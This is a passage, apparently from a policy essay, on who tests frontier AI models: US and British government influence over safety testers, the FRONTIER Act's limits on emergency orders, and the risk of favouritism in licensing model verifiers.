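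The US government used its influence over American developers to put its own testers ahead of Britain's. Earlier in 2026, it had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Britain has interests too. NDTV Profit describes AISI as central to the country's attempt to keep a foothold in AI. A government that wants its companies to beat China's, or its army to use their models, may not want to publish a serious fault in those models. It could also use safety as a pretext to punish a company that has criticised it.

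Amodei recognises this danger and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The FRONTIER Act offers some. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, an emergency order would lapse after 45 days, or after 90 if the Secretary of Commerce made a full written finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits would probably improve on the informal pressure of September 2026, when two companies withheld their models from AISI after a request that the White House had not publicly explained.

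The bill does less to prevent favouritism towards verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who grants and revokes verifiers' licences, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could license lenient verifiers. Both the Illinois act and the federal bill also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so an auditor would not have to consider what could go wrong when the government lawfully uses a model.
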